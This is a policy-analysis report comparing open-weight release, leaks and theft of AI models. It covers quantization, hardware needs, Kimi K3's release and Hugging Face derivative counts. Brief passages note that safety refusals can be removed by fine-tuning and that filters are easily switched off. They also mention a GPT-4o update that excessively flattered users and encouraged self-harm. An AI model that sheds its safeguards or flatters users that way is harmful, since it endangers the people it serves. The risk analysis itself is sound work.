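# Public release and secret theft of AI models: what the surrounding ecosystem adds to the spread of capability

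## Three ways weights leave a developer, and what differs between them

A large AI model, of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which the model works through many examples and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, publish the weights for anyone to download. Governments and researchers have argued for years about whether publication spreads dangerous abilities, and they sometimes compare it with theft, the other obvious way for a model to get out. The comparison is awkward because many people shrink a published model, retrain it, write guides to it and rent out access to it, while a thief who keeps quiet has only the weights.

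### What is in the file

NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defined weights in a 2024 report as the numerical parameters that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Running a model, or inference, means loading those numbers into the memory of suitable processors, along with code that describes how they fit together. For a language model, the software splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts them to numbers, and passes these through successive layers of arithmetic with the weights. This produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. None of these steps requires the developer's involvement, so someone with the weights, the code and the machines can run the model offline.

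Whether a model will help with a crime depends partly on its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safeguards that developers build into a model's parameters from safeguards that operate around a running model. During training, developers reward a model for declining to help with, say, a bomb, and the habit of declining is stored in the weights, so it is copied along with them. System-level safeguards are the filters that screen prompts and answers, the monitoring that looks for suspicious use, and the bans on accounts that break the rules. These stay with the developer when someone copies the weights.

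A developer can publish a filter alongside its weights, but anyone who runs the model can trivially switch it off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Trained refusals are harder to remove. Even so, Casper and colleagues think that enough further training on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that a developer can at most hope to make the process onerous. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data can prevent malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. The resulting gaps in the model's knowledge are present in every copy of the weights, whoever obtains it.

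Quantization, a common operation on weights, stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory, usually with some loss of quality. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 50 gigabytes at 4 bits.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. People use it to teach a model a language or a trade, or to remove its refusals.

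A derivative is a model made from another by further training, merging, compression or editing. A safety-removed model is a derivative altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and its users tend to call it "uncensored". NTIA notes that customizing a model takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training one from scratch, and expects the gap to keep widening.

### The three routes

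**Open-weight release.** The developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, under some licence. Journalists often call this open source, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the term overstates what is released, because many such releases leave out the training data or the full code needed to rebuild the model from scratch. Anyone who downloads the file holds the weights. Most people get it from Hugging Face, a site that stores models, though Mistral AI, a French developer, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

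Anyone may lawfully work on a released model within the terms of its licence. Some licences impose almost no conditions, while others forbid particular uses. These bans are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite explicit licence terms. Nothing about public release prevents people from sharing the models they modify, and many do. Plenty of work still stays private. For example, a bank that fine-tunes a model on its own records is unlikely to upload it.

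**Public leak.** The weights become publicly downloadable without the developer's permission, as happened to Meta's LLaMA in 2023. The holders can again be anyone who finds the file, but they have no licence, so only the developer and the people it authorises are clearly entitled to modify the model or pass it on. Others can still do both, though it is unclear how many will take the legal risk. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from hosting sites is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but that motivated ones find copies elsewhere. Large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, as NTIA observes, so there is an operator who can be sent a takedown request.

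**Secret theft.** Someone steals the weights and shares them with a few partners at most. None of them may lawfully work on the model, and any improvements they make stay within the group. The stolen model can be more capable than any publicly available one, since closed models are on average more capable than open ones.

It is hard to say how often model weights are stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but events in the autumn of 2026 have made this less certain. Fireworks AI, an inference provider (a company that runs models on its own machines and sells access to them), suffered two break-ins that October. The company admitted that intruders had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights, according to 林 (2026) in *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese press report. It isn't clear which break-in exposed the weights. UNN's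 *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* ties "partially created" models to the earlier one, while Инк, a Russian business outlet, lists model weights among the losses from the later one.

None of the three accounts establishes that anyone took a working model. 林 also connects the affair with "LLMjacking", in which criminals resell access to other people's models, a trade that depends more on stolen credentials and computing time than on a copy of the weights. So the case shows that intruders reached weights, or parts of them, on a host's machines, but not what a thief can do with a whole model. More generally, a theft that stays secret leaves no public record, so almost any claim about a lone thief has to be inferred from other cases.

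The three routes describe how a copy first left the developer, but its status can change later. Secret theft becomes a public leak as soon as the thief posts the file, and a public copy can't reliably be made secret again. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update to the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published that model's weights.

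### Many holders, and many hands

Many of the fears about release also apply to theft. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to match access to a model's capability, lists what changes when somebody downloads a model's weights. A developer who hosts a model can monitor usage, limit it, revoke access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. The developer loses these controls over a downloaded copy, and its new holder can fine-tune it, combine it with other models, remove the safety mechanisms, quantize it, build it into an autonomous agent and redistribute the result. A lone thief with enough skill and hardware can do all of this in secret except redistribute the model.

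This is roughly why Bengio and colleagues can say that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of released ones. They add that theft could be worse, because the thief may face none of the mitigations that accompany a release and none of the legal or commercial pressure on a developer. That seems right for a single, capable, malicious holder, but it is little help in estimating how many other people end up able to use the model.

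Public release differs from secret theft in two ways in how it spreads capability. Many people hold the weights, and many people improve them and share the improvements. Writers on the subject usually treat these two changes as one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), for example, places the critical boundary at the point where weights become publicly available. That boundary suits a developer deciding whether to publish, since publishing brings both changes, but it is less help in working out which of the two spreads capability.

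At least in principle, a model can be posted publicly without becoming widely available in practice. In a comment that NTIA quotes, GitHub, a site where programmers share code, wrote that for material posted publicly online "the default state is obscurity", and that real availability depends on activity in the ecosystem and on the channels of distribution. GitHub was arguing against government restrictions, so it had a reason to play down the effect of posting a file. Its observation still seems sound, because nobody has to convert a model for home computers or write instructions for it merely because it is downloadable.

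Separating the two differences gives three stages:

1. *One holder.* A single actor, or a small closed circle, has the weights and does all its own work on them. Secret theft belongs here.
2. *Many holders without shared work.* Anyone can get the file, but each holder has to solve every problem alone. A fresh leak starts here, and so does an obscure release.
3. *Many holders with shared work.* Anyone can get the file and also what other people have made from it. A popular open-weight release belongs here, and a leak may arrive here if enough people are willing to work on it in the open.

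How many users sharing adds depends on who has the hardware to run the model, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10,000 people download a model too big for their computers, and 200 of them know how to compress it by quantization. If nobody shares anything, only those 200 can use the model. If one of them posts a smaller copy that fits, all 10,000 can. Now suppose the model is so large that, even compressed, it runs only on machines owned by 20 organisations, each with engineers who can do the compression. Sharing then saves them some time but adds no users, unless one of them hosts the model for others.

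Tse and colleagues observe that a single modification can give many users a model with compromised safeguards once the modified copy circulates. They note separately that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the misuse risk at the frontier among well-resourced actors. Shared work may therefore matter a great deal or rather little for a given model, depending on how far compression and hosting make it usable by people who could not otherwise run it.

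The middle stage is the weakest part of the scheme because pure cases are hard to find. People who find a file useful tend to talk about it, and a file that nobody talks about tends to have few holders. Most evidence about this stage will come from a model's early days and from models that never caught on, which may have been worse to begin with.

### What counts as spread

Proliferation here means growth in the number and kinds of actors who can use a capability. Having a copy of the weights doesn't guarantee the ability to use them. Casper and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, but one server may download the same file many times, and a person may download it and never get it to run. People can also use the model without holding the weights, by renting access from an inference provider.

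Ecosystem amplification is the part of this growth that comes from other people's public work on a model, meaning the usable capability that work adds beyond possession of the weights. Not all of that work improves the model. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals, as Tse and colleagues note, and anyone who builds on the resulting model inherits the weakened refusals.

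Measuring amplification also requires separating general-purpose tools from model-specific work. General-purpose tools are public software and methods that work on many models, including ones their developers never saw. A thief can download a program that quantizes models, for example, as easily as a student can, without telling anyone which model it is for. Model-specific work consists of conversions, fixes, fine-tunes, guides and hosting for one model. NTIA cites Taiwan LLM, which Lin and Chen fine-tuned in 2023 to suit Taiwan's language and culture. Their work reaches others as a new set of weights derived from one existing model, and it doesn't help someone who has an unrelated model. Much of what redistributors do is also model-specific. They repackage other people's models in formats that are easier to run, and a repackaged copy of one model is no use to a thief who has a different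 one.

The distinction is clear for a single model but blurs over time. Programmers write and test general-purpose tools largely on models whose weights they can get, so years of open releases have probably improved the tools available to everyone, including thieves. Withholding one more model would not remove those tools, so they don't count towards the amplification of any particular release, even though open models as a group helped to produce them.

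It is not yet known whether capability spreads more when one holder becomes many or when those holders begin to share their work. Estimating each step's share requires counts of derivatives, hosts and users, and the answer probably differs between actors. An intelligence agency that steals a model may lose little by working alone. A teenager with a gaming computer can probably do nothing with a bare file of several hundred gigabytes, but a good deal with a compressed copy and a page of instructions. A criminal group with some money and no machine-learning engineers might or might not depend on shared work.

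## From a file of weights to a working model: code, compression, hardware and documentation

A model's weights are useful only if a computer performs the right calculations on them, and someone who has only the weights must first work out what those calculations are. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, shows how much work this can take. The company announced the model in mid-July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), more than any earlier open model, according to the company's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). Its internal design was also new, so existing software couldn't run it without changes.

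### Code, tokenizer and prompt format

Weights come as a large set of grids of numbers, each with a name and a size. An engineer can guess a good deal from the names and sizes, but they don't fully specify the order of the operations or the formulas applied between them. The developer normally supplies these details in a configuration file and some code. Liu's *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*, a copy of an earlier Moonshot release, contains 62 files of weights, along with a configuration file, a Python script, a prompt template, default settings for generating text, and guides to deploying the model and connecting it with other software.

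This step takes almost no work if the model's design is familiar. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.6 Deployment Guide* says that K2.6 has the same architecture as K2.5 and that users can reuse the deployment method directly.

K3 was harder because its design broke an assumption in the software that runs models. Most language models keep a record of every earlier token in a conversation, called the key-value cache, and consult it when they produce the next one. The cache grows with the text. In 69 of K3's 93 layers, Moonshot replaced this mechanism with Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it at each token, so long texts take less memory and computation. vLLM is an open-source serving engine, a program that loads a model and answers requests to it. Like other engines, it saves work by reusing the cache when two requests begin with the same text. A running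 summary can be reused only if the engine saved it at exactly the right point, and saving it at every point takes too much memory.

In a preview five days before the release, vLLM (2026) described how its developers had reworked the engine's memory management to deal with this. Moonshot had shared details of the architecture before the release and contributed the first version of the integration, including code for the caching problem, while NVIDIA and AMD wrote routines for their own chips. The vLLM team had also asked Moonshot to announce the model first and release the weights later, so that volunteers and companies would have a stable target. Even so, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), only ready-made software images worked on release day, because the engine relied on other components that were unfinished. Anyone who had K3's weights in June, without Moonshot's description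 or those engineers, would have had to do all of this work alone.

The tokenizer, which turns text into numbered tokens, is much smaller. K3's has about 160,000 entries. With another model's tokenizer, the numbers would refer to the wrong tokens and the output would be nonsense. Developers routinely publish their tokenizers, and anyone can copy one in seconds, but guessing a missing one would be very hard.

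Mistakes in the prompt format are harder to notice. Developers train chat models on conversations in which special tokens mark where the instructions, the user's message and the answer begin. If the software puts these tokens in the wrong places, the model usually still answers, but less well. In *81 posts tagged “llama”*, his running notes from 2023 and 2024, the programmer Willison complains that developers documented these formats thinly, and praises Meta's documentation for Llama 3 as the clearest he had seen. Most developers publish a text template, but K3's prompts are built by a Python program, which the vLLM team had to reimplement along with a parser for the model's output.

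K3 also needs its earlier reasoning included in its input. In an example from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, a user asks for three random numbers, and K3 generates five in its hidden reasoning but gives the user only three. If the user then asks for the other two, K3 can answer only if the software has passed that reasoning back to it. Moonshot warns that output may become highly unstable when software drops this history, and a user who didn't know this might well conclude that the model was bad.

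### Memory and compression

To run at a useful speed, a model has to sit in fast memory, normally the memory of graphics processors (GPUs) or similar accelerators. The space that the weights take up is easy to calculate:

*memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8*

A model with 27 billion parameters at 16 bits each needs 54 gigabytes (GB) of memory for its weights (27 × 16 ÷ 8). At 4 bits it needs 13.5 GB. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters need 1,400 GB at 4 bits, so holding the weights alone takes at least 18 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each, such as NVIDIA's H100.

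| Model | Bits per parameter | Memory for weights | 80 GB accelerators, weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 16 | 54 GB | 1 |
| 27 billion parameters | 4 | 13.5 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16 | 810 GB | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8 | 405 GB | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 | 700 GB | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 350 GB | 5 |

Quantization rounds a model's weights so that each can be stored in fewer bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. To make the most of those 16 values, the software divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. In MXFP4, the format Moonshot chose for K3, a block is 32 weights and the scale is a power of two. Each weight becomes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, multiplied by the scale. If the scale is 0.25, a weight of 0.42 is stored as 1.5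 and read back as 0.375, while 0.90 is stored as 4 and read back as 1.0. Rounding introduces small errors in the weights, but each output combines thousands of weights, so many of the errors cancel.

Hyperstack, a GPU rental company, points out that the shared exponent, or scale, is stored in addition to each weight's 4 bits. At 8 bits for every 32 weights, it raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and K3's size to about 1.49 TB. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the actual download is 1.56 TB. The difference is presumably due to parts of the model that Moonshot kept at higher precision.

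The quality lost to rounding depends on the model, the method and the task. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) says only that compression can reduce performance and that the techniques depend on the task. The loss should grow quickly at low bit counts, since 8 bits allow 256 values, 4 bits allow 16, and 2 bits allow 4. An average score can also hide damage to a particular skill, so a compressed model that chats fluently may still be worse than the original at long chains of reasoning or in a less common language.

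Developers can reduce the loss by training the model to tolerate compression. From the first stage of fine-tuning onward, Moonshot used quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. People who download K3 therefore get a 4-bit model tuned by its developer and don't have to compress it to that level themselves. The drawback is that Moonshot has already made most of the easy reductions in size. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts a model to a quarter of its size, while going from 4 to 2 only halves it.

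For other models and formats, outsiders often do the conversion. Wafer AI's *Kimi K2.6 MXFP4*, for example, is a repackaged version of an earlier Moonshot model. *Kimi K3*, a listing on the computer-rental site Vast.ai, offers 1-bit and 2-bit versions of K3 that Unsloth, a well-known redistributor, made to fit on a single machine. By the formula, these still need at least 350 GB and 700 GB respectively, far more than a gaming computer can handle. A small file is also no evidence that the model still works well.

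### Why serving takes more than the weights

A running model also needs memory for the key-value cache and for intermediate results. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the total is around 20% more than the weights alone. In their example, the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 GB at 16 bits, which fits on 11 H100s. A conversation at the model's full length of 128,000 tokens adds 123 GB of cache and raises the number of H100s to 12. At early 2025 prices, the GPUs alone cost at least $300,000. The 20% rule gives about 1.9 TB for K3, whose weights actually take up 1.56 TB. That would require 24 accelerators of 80 GB, though the rule is less reliable for K3 because of its unusual memory.

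K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, a routing step picks 16 of its 896 small sub-networks ("experts"), so the model uses only about 104 billion of its parameters at a time. This saves arithmetic but very little memory, since the next token may use different experts and all of them have to be ready. Software can keep some of them in slower memory or on disk, but the model then runs much more slowly. For a single user, speed depends mostly on how fast the machine can read the weights. Willison quotes a 2023 comparison by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an Apple M2 laptop had a twentieth of the memory speed of an A100, then a common data-centre GPU, so it could be expected to run a small model about 20 times more slowly.

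Accelerators also tend to come in machines of eight, so the requirement rises in steps. K3 barely fits on one machine with eight NVIDIA B300s, according to the vLLM team, and needs at least 16 of the older B200s. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators with fast links between them for serving K3 efficiently to many users, but a patient owner can manage with far fewer.

### Engines and packaged formats

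vLLM is built for servers. It splits a model across several GPUs, handles many requests together, and lets other programs talk to the model in the same way as they would to OpenAI's service. SGLang is a rival engine that does much the same job.

llama.cpp is for smaller machines, including laptops. It reads GGUF, a format that puts the weights, usually in compressed form, into one file together with the information needed to load them. Ollama hides the remaining steps. As Willison described it in 2023, the user installs an application, which downloads a model from Ollama's own collection and opens a chat window in the terminal. Mozilla's llamafile, from the same year, went further and packed the model and the program into a single file. Willison's notes also include a test of Vicuna-13B, a 13-billion-parameter derivative of LLaMA, on a rented GPU costing about 62 cents an hour. At 4 bits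 it took 7.5 GB, against 6.5 GB by the formula, and produced 20 tokens a second.

These programs are general-purpose tools, but each needs added code before it can run a model with a new architecture. An Ollama user can't run a GGUF file of a model that llama.cpp doesn't support. After a public release, only a few people need to add the support, and everyone else gets it with the next update. Some of the work also helps other models. The vLLM team says that the caching changes made for K3 now benefit every model that mixes the two kinds of memory in a similar way, which presumably includes unpublished models.

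### What Moonshot released with K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights with a technical report, fast attention routines, a communication library and tools for running AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). *Kimi K3*, an outside inventory of the release by Diogenes, counts six code repositories under permissive licences, with a stricter licence on the weights. K3 itself wrote two of the six repositories, which Moonshot labels as demonstrations.

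The Kimi K3 technical report runs to 47 pages. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* lists its topics as architecture, data, training, serving and evaluation. For someone trying to run the model, the report mainly shortens the work of writing or checking the architecture code.

Moonshot AI's *FlashKDA* is a set of kernels, low-level routines that carry out the new attention calculation quickly on a GPU. It saves a specialist's work, but only for owners of NVIDIA chips from the H100 generation or later. An outside programmer, Shikhar Mishra, made the kernels faster on the H100 and published the result. Within a day, the vLLM team had tested his changes on newer chips and adopted them.

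When the experts in a mixture-of-experts model are spread across GPUs, the popular experts overload some GPUs while others sit idle. Moonshot AI's *MoonEP* copies busy experts to other GPUs as the model runs, so that each GPU processes the same number of tokens. Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI Open Sources MoonEP Parallelism Library* (2026) describes it as a tool for both training and inference. It is useful to an organisation with a large cluster, but not to someone who can't load the model. The third library, AgentENV, runs the isolated virtual machines in which Moonshot trained K3 to act as an agent, so it helps people who want to train the model further.

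Inferact, which had helped integrate K3 into vLLM, trained a small companion model that predicts several tokens ahead for K3 to check in one pass. On 16 NVIDIA GB300 chips, this raised K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second. Google Cloud published instructions for running K3 on its rented machines.

Most of this work makes K3 cheaper or faster for organisations that could already run it. It adds users indirectly, because those organisations can then offer the model to others at a lower price. Willison found seven companies already offering the model on release day.

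### Settings that work

A holder with the right code and enough memory can still fail on details. Shortly after K3's release, a user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page described running it on 16 H200s, NVIDIA GPUs with 141 GB of memory each. The account is unusually specific, but it comes from one person and nobody seems to have checked it. With SGLang, the weights took up 102.75 GB on each GPU and the cache another 7.95 GB. The cache had room for about 309,000 tokens, less than a third of the million that K3 supports in principle. The model produced 16.8 tokens a second for one user and about 147 a second in total for 54 simultaneous requests.

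SGLang's official recipe needed two fixes. The user had to specify which network card to use on each machine and move the folder for temporary files, where 16 processes were overwriting one another's work. vLLM failed altogether. It loaded about 130 GB onto each GPU, and doubling the number of GPUs hardly lowered that figure, which suggests that each GPU was keeping its own copy of data the GPUs should have shared.

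The official labels were little help. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), the setup recipe from release day, lists the H200 as verified, but according to the user, a setting it recommends stops the program with an error on that chip. SGLang's recipe worked but was labelled "unverified".

Recipes do improve. By the autumn, a later version of the page, vLLM's *Kimi K3*, specified the driver, the software image and dozens of options for particular machines. It warns that on AMD's chips, a mismatch between two settings can corrupt the output without producing an error message. Someone without a published recipe or a forum to ask would have to discover such faults by noticing wrong answers.

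### Which step stops whom

Memory is nearly always the main constraint for a hobbyist. A 27-billion-parameter model won't fit on a 24 GB gaming card at 16 bits per parameter, but at 4 bits it fits with room for a cache. Once somebody has posted the compressed file and llama.cpp supports the model's design, the hobbyist only has to install the software and download the file. Despite this shared work, hobbyists can still use K3 only by renting access to it.

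A criminal group can run the 27-billion-parameter model as easily as the hobbyist can, but running K3 takes both money and skill. Sixteen H200s cost about half a million dollars before servers and networking, based on the price of roughly $32,000 each that Solaiman and colleagues gave for early 2025. Renting them takes much less money up front but leaves an account and a payment trail with a cloud company. A published recipe doesn't lower the price of the machines, but it may let a competent system administrator do the work of a specialist in model serving, so shared work probably makes the biggest difference to groups that have the money but lack the specialist.

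A company can budget for hardware, and is more likely to be limited by engineering time. With ready-made software support, it doesn't have to write kernels or hunt for silent errors, which few firms outside the AI industry have the staff to do. The company also has to check the licence, which requires larger businesses that sell access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

States with large computing programmes have the machines and can hire the engineers. Working out the architecture is the step most likely to delay them, and only if the weights arrive without code or a description. Even with Moonshot's full cooperation, several companies were still finishing K3's integration five days before the release. A team with only the weights would probably need weeks at least, though much less if the design resembles a model that is already public.

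## Measuring how many derivatives a release produces, and how fast

Outsiders who convert or retrain a published model often upload the result to Hugging Face, where anyone can count it. The site had more than 2 million public models in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026), and many of them are modified copies of other models. Counting these copies comes closest to directly measuring ecosystem amplification, but the count depends on labels that uploaders add themselves, and most of the copies have hardly any users.

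### Reconstructing a family tree

Every model on Hugging Face has a metadata record that lists its name, upload date, licence, downloads and tags. Someone who uploads a fine-tuned model can add a tag that begins "base_model:finetune:" and ends with the parent model's name. Similar tags mark quantizations, merges (which combine the weights of two or more models) and adapters (small sets of extra weights loaded on top of an unchanged model).

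In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these labels to map the whole site. They retrieved all 1.86 million model records, 1,000 at a time, then fetched each model's card, its page of documentation. They built family trees from this metadata by drawing each model as a point and each label as an arrow from parent to child.

One of their examples is IBM's Granite 3.1, whose tree has 147 members. The original has 18 direct children: five fine-tunes and 13 quantizations. Only two, both fine-tunes, have children of their own, but the tree reaches a fifth generation through them.

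A quantized version of Granite counts as one derivative, just as a fine-tuned version does, although it has had no further training. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses a similarly broad definition but doesn't count models that copy only the architecture or the code.

Researchers also have to choose which models count as one family. Laufer and colleagues treat each size of a model as the root of a separate tree, so a total for "Qwen" combines many trees. For example, they don't count Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B, two sizes of the same Alibaba model, as relatives.

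### Broad, shallow trees

For much of their analysis, Laufer and colleagues used only the fine-tuning links, of which they found 191,072. About 41,000 of these fine-tunes (roughly one in five) started from another fine-tune, and only about 11,000 (one in 17) were at least one further step removed. A few lineages run to nearly 40 generations, but many of the family trees consist mostly of direct descendants of one popular model.

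The fine-tunes are also concentrated among a few parents. Laufer and colleagues counted almost 120 million pairs of siblings, or about 1,250 siblings for the average fine-tune. People who adapt models seem mostly to start from the same few originals rather than build on each other's results. If so, a family of 10,000 derivatives contains much less accumulated improvement than its size suggests, though unlabelled parents could make the family trees look shallower than they are.

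Children tend to list fewer languages than their parents, often only English. Their model cards are about half as long on average, and about 30% contain a phrase such as "automatically generated", so they may give a newcomer little help. The licence changes in about 15% of cases, usually to something more permissive. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the agreement, yet children of Gemma models that change licence most often move to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such terms. Relabelling a model doesn't remove the original conditions, but it suggests that many uploaders don't worry much about them.

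The ten largest families grew along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, before levelling off. An early count is therefore a poor guide to a family's eventual size unless one knows where on the curve the count falls.

### Which derivatives people download

Uploads measure the supply of derivatives. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, measured demand using the site's internal logs of weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 models, fewer than half of the 1.88 million on the site, accounted for 97.6% of downloads.

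Hugging Face's labels often omit a model's parent, so the team hired annotators to trace parentage by hand. They did this for the 200 most-downloaded models of each week, 2,875 models in all, which made up 49.6% of downloads. (Hugging Face's spring 2026 report gives the same 49.6% as the share of the top 200 models alone, which looks like a garbled version of this figure.)

Within that sample, supervised fine-tunes, which are models trained further on examples of the desired output, received 21% of downloads. Models with continued pretraining, meaning more of the bulk training on raw text that developers start with, received 16%, and quantized models received 4%. These numbers come from the caption of a diagram and are somewhat uncertain. In a revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence*, submitted to a journal, the caption is unchanged, but the labels inside the diagram give 14.43%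 for fine-tuning, 16.06% for continued pretraining and 2.33% for quantization. The authors don't explain the difference, which may come from how they grouped the categories.

Even if the caption is right, its percentages are easy to misread. They are shares of downloads, not of derivatives, so they don't conflict with the Granite tree, where quantizations outnumber fine-tunes. The sample also goes back to 2020, when most downloads were of small models that classify or index text, which hardly anyone needed to compress. Quantized models rose from 1.1% of the sample's downloads in 2023 to 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. The 4% figure is almost certainly too low for the large chat models that worry governments.

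The clearest sign of shared work in either study is the popularity of redistributors, accounts that repackage other developers' models. Between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, which converts models for a desktop program called LM Studio, received 16.4% of all downloads of models less than a year old. DeepSeek's own account received 9.6% and Qwen's 4.6%. Two other redistributors, comfy and mlx-community, received 5.4% and 2.6%. Longpre and colleagues give the three redistributors' combined share as over 22%, though the figures in their table add up to 24.4%. Comfy's files are largely for generating images and video, so the share for language models alone is smaller.

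Presumably these users chose a converted copy because it was easier to run than the original. Some could have converted the model themselves with public software, and others would have gone without it, but download logs don't distinguish the two groups. The share of downloads that passes through redistributors is therefore closer to an upper limit on what their conversions add than to an estimate.

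A download of a redistributed model can be credited to the uploader or the original developer, depending on the question. If somebody downloads LM Studio's copy of a Qwen model, LM Studio has made the model more convenient to use, but its capability comes from Alibaba's work. Longpre and colleagues credit the uploader in their rankings, but for some charts they trace each file back to its original model and credit that model's developer.

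### The newest counts

Qwen has more derivatives than any other family. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, counts 151,448 Qwen derivatives. That is 2.6 times the total for Meta and 4.7 times the number for Meta's Llama models. The table's numbers for Meta and Llama are Hugging Face's Qwen count divided by those ratios. Alibaba's own figure for Qwen, given to Fortune (2026), is more than 300,000.

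| Family | Derivatives, August 2026 | Downloads | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, as Hugging Face counts it | 151,448 | – | Constellation Research |
| Qwen, as Alibaba counts it | over 300,000 | over 3 billion in six months | Fortune |
| Google | 82,506 | 418 million in 2026 | both |
| Meta | about 58,000 | 227 million in 2026 | both |
| Llama only | about 32,000 | – | Constellation Research |

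The twofold gap between counts of the same family in the same month is a reason for caution about all such totals. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* mentions that Alibaba also publishes Qwen on its own platform, ModelScope. Alibaba may be including derivatives there, and it may also define derivatives more loosely. The figure of 3 billion downloads in six months, or 500 million a month, is even harder to reconcile with other data. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion downloads for all of Hugging Face over five years, after removing repeats. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the open-model ecosystem, puts Qwen at 87.5 million downloads in December 2025. Qwen has certainly grown since then, but much of the difference probably comes from what each party counts as a download.

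Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day during the first seven months of 2026. At that pace, 25% to 29% of its total appeared in those months, which suggests steady reuse as well as bursts after each launch. Older families can also keep attracting derivatives. *The ATOM Report* found that Llama and Google's Gemma each accounted for about 10% of new derivatives, despite few releases over the previous year.

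Counts for individual models at a fixed time after release are much scarcer, and there seem to be no comparable counts for the first day. By one informal tally, DeepSeek's R1 models had about 550 derivatives and about 3 million downloads a week after their release in January 2025. That averages nearly 80 derivatives a day, or about 40% of the daily rate for the whole Qwen family in 2026.

OpenAI's gpt-oss did better still in the summer of 2025. Within weeks of the release, the 20-billion-parameter version had 2.0 million downloads from OpenAI's own page, and the 120-billion version had 430,000. Three conversions of the smaller model, by lmstudio-community and Unsloth, had another 1.46 million, so redistributors supplied about 38% of the downloads of the five most popular files. The larger model caught on later. Casper and colleagues put it at 3 million downloads a month, about seven times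 its early total.

### A strong model that few people downloaded

Moonshot AI published Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. It beat the original DeepSeek R1 on all eight of the agency's benchmarks, and it beat gpt-oss on seven, losing only on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Yet a month after release it had only 10% of the downloads that R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% of gpt-oss's. (The two ratios also imply that gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1.)

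The most likely reason is size. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, so its weights take up about 500 GB at 4 bits, while the smaller gpt-oss model needs about 10 GB and fits on a good gaming graphics card. CAISI published only the ratios and doesn't say whether it combined the two sizes of gpt-oss. If it did, most of the gap with gpt-oss may come from people who couldn't have run K2 Thinking. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the full R1 is also far too big for a home computer. R1 benefited from worldwide news coverage, and DeepSeek released smaller models under the same name.

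Lambert, who tracks the uptake of open models, devised a measure that allows for size. Lambert (2026), in *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)*, defines a model's score as

*score = the model's downloads ÷ the median downloads of the top ten models in its size class*

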